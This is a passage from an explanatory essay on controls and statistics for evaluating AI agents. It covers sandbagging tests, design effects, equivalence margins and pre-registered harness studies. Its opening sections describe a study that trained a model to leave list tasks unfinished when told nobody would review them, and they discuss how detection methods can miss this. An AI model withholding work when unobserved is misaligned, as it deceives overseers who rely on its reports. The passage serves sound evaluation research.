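A test may find no sign of withheld work because the model withheld none or because the test can't detect it. A positive control helps distinguish these possibilities by applying the test to a case where the behaviour is known to be present. Cacioli's request for the least likely answer served as a positive control because it showed that some of the models could score below chance.

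Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built a positive control for unfinished work. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on lists of 8 to 14 easy items, such as sentences to translate or definitions to write. The answers in the training examples covered the whole list when the system prompt indicated that somebody would review them, but only the first 25–60% of the items when it indicated that nobody would. In one example, the user asks the model to categorize ten customer-support tickets, and the unreviewed answer ends after six without comment. They trained a partner model on the same requests, always with complete answers.

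The researchers then tried ten ways of drawing out the hidden behaviour without the system prompt that triggered it. Some supplied the opening words of an answer, while others gave the model a different persona. None of the ten distinguished the trained model from its partner, so an auditor who used only these methods and found nothing would have no grounds for clearing the model. However, the researchers limited each answer to 400 tokens, which may have cut off complete answers to the longer lists and made the two models look more alike.

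Kane and colleagues' own method worked better. They briefly trained each model on obvious examples of the behaviour, letting only a random subset of its parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. For unfinished lists, the model that already had the tendency learned faster than its partner, and the difference was clearest when 10–50% of the parameters could change. For most of the other behaviours tested, such as flattering the user or ignoring a stated danger, it was clearest at 3–10%.

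The method performed worse when the researchers removed the partner model and compared different behaviours instead. With 5% of the numbers free to change, it identified four of the five hidden behaviours but missed unfinished work, which was hard for all five trained models to learn, including the one that already had the tendency. Kane and colleagues suspect the list format is responsible, since their other examples are in prose. An evaluator who had checked the method only on flattery would have overestimated its ability to detect unfinished work. The positive control should therefore involve the same kind of shortfall as the real investigation.

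The method also requires access to the model's training and examples of the suspected behaviour, and its rate of false alarms is unknown. An evaluator who can guess the trigger can use a simpler test, which is to give the model the same list with and without the promise of review and count the completed items. This test still needs careful wording. In the published example about support tickets, the reviewed version mentions an audit "for task completion", while the other mentions only that answers reach the user unfiltered. The audit sentence might lead even an ordinary model to complete more items by making the request clearer.

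This trained model also shows why responding to oversight doesn't establish purpose. It can complete the list, but it stops early when the prompt indicates that nobody will look. The model learned this from thousands of examples that paired certain phrases with short answers, and a habit tied to those phrases would be enough to produce the behaviour. To argue that the model has a goal, the evaluator would need to show that the behaviour carries over to situations unlike the examples, such as one where the model could infer from a log file that the reviewer is away.

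For the invoice job, a basic positive control needs no training. The evaluator can instruct some agents to stop after 70 invoices and report that they have finished, then mix their logs with those from ordinary runs and test whether the method identifies the instructed runs. The mix should also include runs with a known innocent cause, such as a file reader that fails after the seventieth invoice. If the method labels those as withheld work too, its results can't support a claim that an agent stopped on purpose. This check is only a minimum, because an agent following an explicit instruction to stop may do so more crudely than one that learned during training to stop.

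## How much evidence does a control need?

Suppose an agent does a job of 20 items five times with a form to fill in for each item, and five times without the form. It completes 96 of 100 items with the form and 68 of 100 without it. If the items were independent of one another, the standard error of the 28-point gap would be

√(0.96 × 0.04/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) ≈ 0.051,

or 5.1 points. The 95% interval would run from about 18 to 38 points, which looks decisive.

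### Items in the same run are not independent

An agent that stops after the twelfth item misses the next eight together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variation that lies between runs rather than within them. With *m* items per run, it inflates the variance of the average by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people in the same neighborhood gave similar answers.

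If the five runs without the form completed 20, 18, 16, 12 and 2 items, ρ would be about 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 items provide about as much information as ten independent ones. If the correlation is the same in both conditions, the interval widens by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2, and extends from about −4 to 60 points. The form may well have helped, but these ten runs can't establish it. Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because the usual formula assumes more than five runs per condition.

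Longer runs would hardly help. Even with 1,000 items per run, the interval would still include zero if the correlation stayed the same. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that correlated observations from one source never provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones, which here means two per run. In that paper's data, ten repeated ratings of an item provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Increasing the number of runs to about 14 per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 28 points.

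The correlation can also be much lower than 0.5, so the evaluator has to estimate it. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes 360 runs, ten for each of 36 facts. The correlation between runs on the same fact was 0.077 and the design effect was 1.69, which still raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only adding new questions reduces it. Smyth and colleagues' 1,140 runs used five folders, so they support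 firmer conclusions about those folders than about file reviews in general.

When tasks come in groups, the evaluator should resample whole groups to calculate the interval. Zhu and colleagues resampled whole workloads and describe the intervals from their five 20-task workloads as only a coarse check. A single run would have been even weaker evidence, because Kimi-K3's repeats of the same stream differed so much.

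### When are two sets of items equally hard?

Suppose the evaluator rewrites 100 invoices for a matched control and gives the model each original and rewritten invoice on its own. The model checks 94 originals and 91 rewritten invoices correctly. In six pairs it is right only on the original, and in three only on the rewritten version. The difference is far from significant (*p* ≈ 0.51), but the evaluator can't conclude that the two sets are equally hard, because the same results are compatible with the rewritten invoices being nearly 8 points harder.

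Before seeing the results, an evaluator who wants to claim equality has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the comparison. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives an equivalent rule that the whole 90% interval must lie within the margin.

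With 100 pairs, the 90% interval for the originals' advantage runs from −1.9 to 7.9 points, which establishes neither a difference nor equivalence within a margin of 5 points. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6 points. The originals would then be significantly easier, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin.

Singh's formula for the number of pairs, at the usual 80% power, comes to

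*n* ≈ 6.18 × *d*/*m*²

Here *d* is the share of pairs in which the model is right on only one version, and *m* is the margin. With *d* = 0.09 and *m* = 0.05, the evaluator needs 223 pairs, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The formula assumes that the two sets are equally hard. If the true difference is 3 points, only 2 points of the margin remain, and the evaluator needs about 1,400 pairs.

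Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one made smaller so it needs less computing power) performs as well as the original. None of the claims used a numerical margin declared in advance.

The equivalence margin has to be small compared with the effect under study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a 5-point margin to compare its best models, and the next group is 30 to 48 points away. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also uses a 5-point margin, but the rival explanation predicts an effect of 5 points or more, so the equivalence result is compatible with an effect at that threshold, as the paper acknowledges. The late and well-timed warnings that Panthi and Abdelfattah compared would count as equivalent with a 10-point margin but not with a 5-point one, because the interval for the difference ran from −4.39 to 6.14.

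Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, applied a declared margin of 10 points to logic puzzles in English and Korean. Eight types of puzzle used the same generating program and settings in both versions, so only the language differed. For the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, the gap between languages ranged from 2.7 points in favor of Korean to 5.0 in favor of English, and the results met the margin.

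The researchers set difficulty by solve rate, adjusting each puzzle generator until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. Size would have been a poor measure of difficulty, because in 7 of the 15 puzzle types the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones.

A control that is matched for one model may not be matched for another. Choi and colleagues tuned their code-breaking puzzles separately in each language. Gemini solved 51.0% of the English puzzles and 54.7% of the Korean ones, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of the English puzzles and 5.7% of the Korean ones.

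### Questions the model has solved once

The test for sandbagging described earlier uses questions that the model has already answered correctly. But one correct answer doesn't mean the model would always get the question right.

Suppose a model always solves 100 of 200 questions and solves each of the others 60% of the time. A plain run solves about 160, and the evaluator keeps those. If the model answers the 160 again under the same conditions, it should solve all 100 reliable ones and about 36 of the other 60. Its score would fall from 100% to about 85% without any suppression, because the model solved some of the kept questions by luck the first time.

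The remedy is to run the model again on the selected questions under the plain condition and use that score as the baseline. If the model then scores 70% when a good score would count against it, the drop to explain is 15 points instead of 30. Keeping only questions that the model has solved twice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the model would still score about 89% on a fresh plain run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

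This kind of selection produced a false result in data from SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs agents on the same tasks with and without skills. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalyzed 1,421 agent-task pairs, each with at most three runs per condition. When they selected pairs that scored at least 80% without skills, adding skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. In runs not used for the selection, the drop was 0.5 points (95% interval from a drop of 4.0 to a rise of 3.1).

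Some of the apparent harm persisted. For combinations selected because skills seemed to hurt, the average loss fell from 56.2 points to 9.9 in the held-back runs (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). Zhang and Long caution that these data can't distinguish harm caused by the skill from disturbances that affected several runs in one condition.

They also tested a rule for leaving skills out whenever an agent did well without them. On the recorded runs, the rule seemed to improve scores by 2.9 points. They then shuffled the labels that marked which runs had skills, so that no real effect of skills could remain, and the rule still seemed to improve scores, by 4.5 points. On held-back runs, the rule's gain was 0.12 points and not significant. Shuffling labels works as a placebo for the analysis and requires no new runs.

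### Perfect scores hide differences

A task and its control can get the same score on single items but have very different pass rates on a long job. Suppose the model gets 50 out of 50 single items right on each. The true error rates could still be 0.1% for one set and 3% for the other, since a model with a 3% error rate gets 50 in a row right about 22% of the time. On a job of 120 items that fails on any error, the model would pass about 89% of the time with the first set and 3% with the second, if errors are independent.

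An evaluator can look for such a difference by testing many more items or by making both sets harder in the same way until the model makes some mistakes, for example by limiting its reasoning. The second method needs fewer items, but a difference that appears with limited reasoning may disappear when the model can reason normally.

In 823 of Zhang and Long's 1,421 combinations, the agent failed every run without skills, so adding skills could not have lowered its score. Skills could not have raised the score in another 259, because the agent already passed every run without them. A count of gains and losses across all combinations partly reflects these limits.

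### Pairing and random order

Giving both conditions the same tasks and analyzing the difference on each task removes much of the variation due to task difficulty. Across the compressed models in Singh's data, pairing cut the number of test items needed to about a quarter. To pair results, the evaluator has to record which task each one belongs to. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept individual results but did not link them across conditions, which ruled out a paired test.

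The evaluator can then calculate the smallest effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the formula as

(*t*₀.₉₇₅ + *t*₀.₈₀) × *s*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of tasks, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between conditions, and the *t* values come from a standard table. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, 20 tasks can detect an effect of about 20 points, and 80 tasks can detect one of about 9.5.

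Pairing doesn't protect against changes over time. If all control runs happen on Monday and all test runs on Friday, an update to the model's service in between will look like an effect of the test condition. Running the two conditions in random order spreads such changes across both. For jobs with many items, the evaluator should also shuffle the items anew for each pair of runs and use the same order for both runs in the pair. Otherwise, an agent that stops early will always miss the same items.

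### Predictions fixed in advance: the GAIA study

An evaluator who has already seen the results can choose the measure or subset of tasks that shows the largest gap. Pre-registration limits this by putting the predictions and the planned analysis on public record before the experiment. Starace (2026) pre-registered *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a study of how much a model's score depends on its harness.

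GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models the same 139 GAIA questions in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. The first harness, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a full plan before acting. Starace calculated intervals by resampling whole questions with all their attempts, which accounts for the correlation between attempts.

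| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The harness changes at least one model's accuracy by 10 points or more on the easier questions | Supported; Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.9% in two harnesses and 22.6% in the third |
| The strongest models depend less on the harness | Not supported overall; Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the larger gaps on the harder questions |
| The planner–actor–rater harness beats ReAct on the harder questions only | Partly supported, and only for Claude models |
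| Planning first helps with questions that include files | Not supported; one of ten comparisons agreed, and only when provider errors counted as failures |

The last prediction did not get a fair test. Only 16 questions included documents, and on the harder ones Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with ReAct, so planning could not have raised their scores. Haiku scored so low on the document questions that its results provide little evidence about whether planning helps.

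Starace's main measure is each model's highest accuracy among the three harnesses minus its lowest. This difference cannot be negative, and random variation alone will make it positive, so an interval that excludes zero, as GPT-5.5's narrowly did on the harder questions, is weak evidence of an effect. Haiku's gap on the easier questions is much more convincing because the interval for its worst harness did not overlap those for the other two.

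Starace lists several departures from the plan. The models ran without the planned reasoning mode, and ReAct kept a different set of tools, so comparisons with ReAct can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the tools. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished normally.

Most of the lost attempts came from an error in Anthropic's web tool, which affected the other two harnesses but never ReAct. Opus's gap on the harder questions is 14 points if these attempts count as failures and 28, the figure Starace highlights, if they are left out. The error began partway through the experiment, so the plan could not have specified how to treat it.

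Neither figure is clearly right. Counting the errors as failures penalizes the harness for a fault in the provider's software. But the error tended to occur after the harness had removed earlier web results from a long history, so leaving out the affected attempts may remove harder questions and make the two harnesses look better than they are. Starace reports both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on this choice. Running the attempts in random order would not have helped, because the error depended on the tools, not the date.

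*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also pre-registered a comparison of harnesses, this time on safety tests, and kept the scorers unaware of the condition. With 62,808 observations, Gringras could show that two of the three harnesses scored within 1 point of the model used directly. The third lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, but 40–89% of that loss came from the harness disrupting the test's format. Even with a very large sample, finding the cause of a difference depends on the design of the controls.

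### What a report should state

- The number of tasks, runs per task and items per run, with the unit that the evaluator treated as independent.
- The difference between conditions on the same tasks, with its interval and the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect.
- For any claim that two conditions are equally hard, the margin, the reason for it and the date on which the evaluator set it.
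- How the evaluator chose the tasks, and the score of a second plain run if earlier success was a condition.
- The share of tasks with perfect or zero scores in each condition.
- The order and dates of the runs, with the model version, provider and harness.
- The predictions made in advance, every departure from the plan, and the results with and without any excluded runs.
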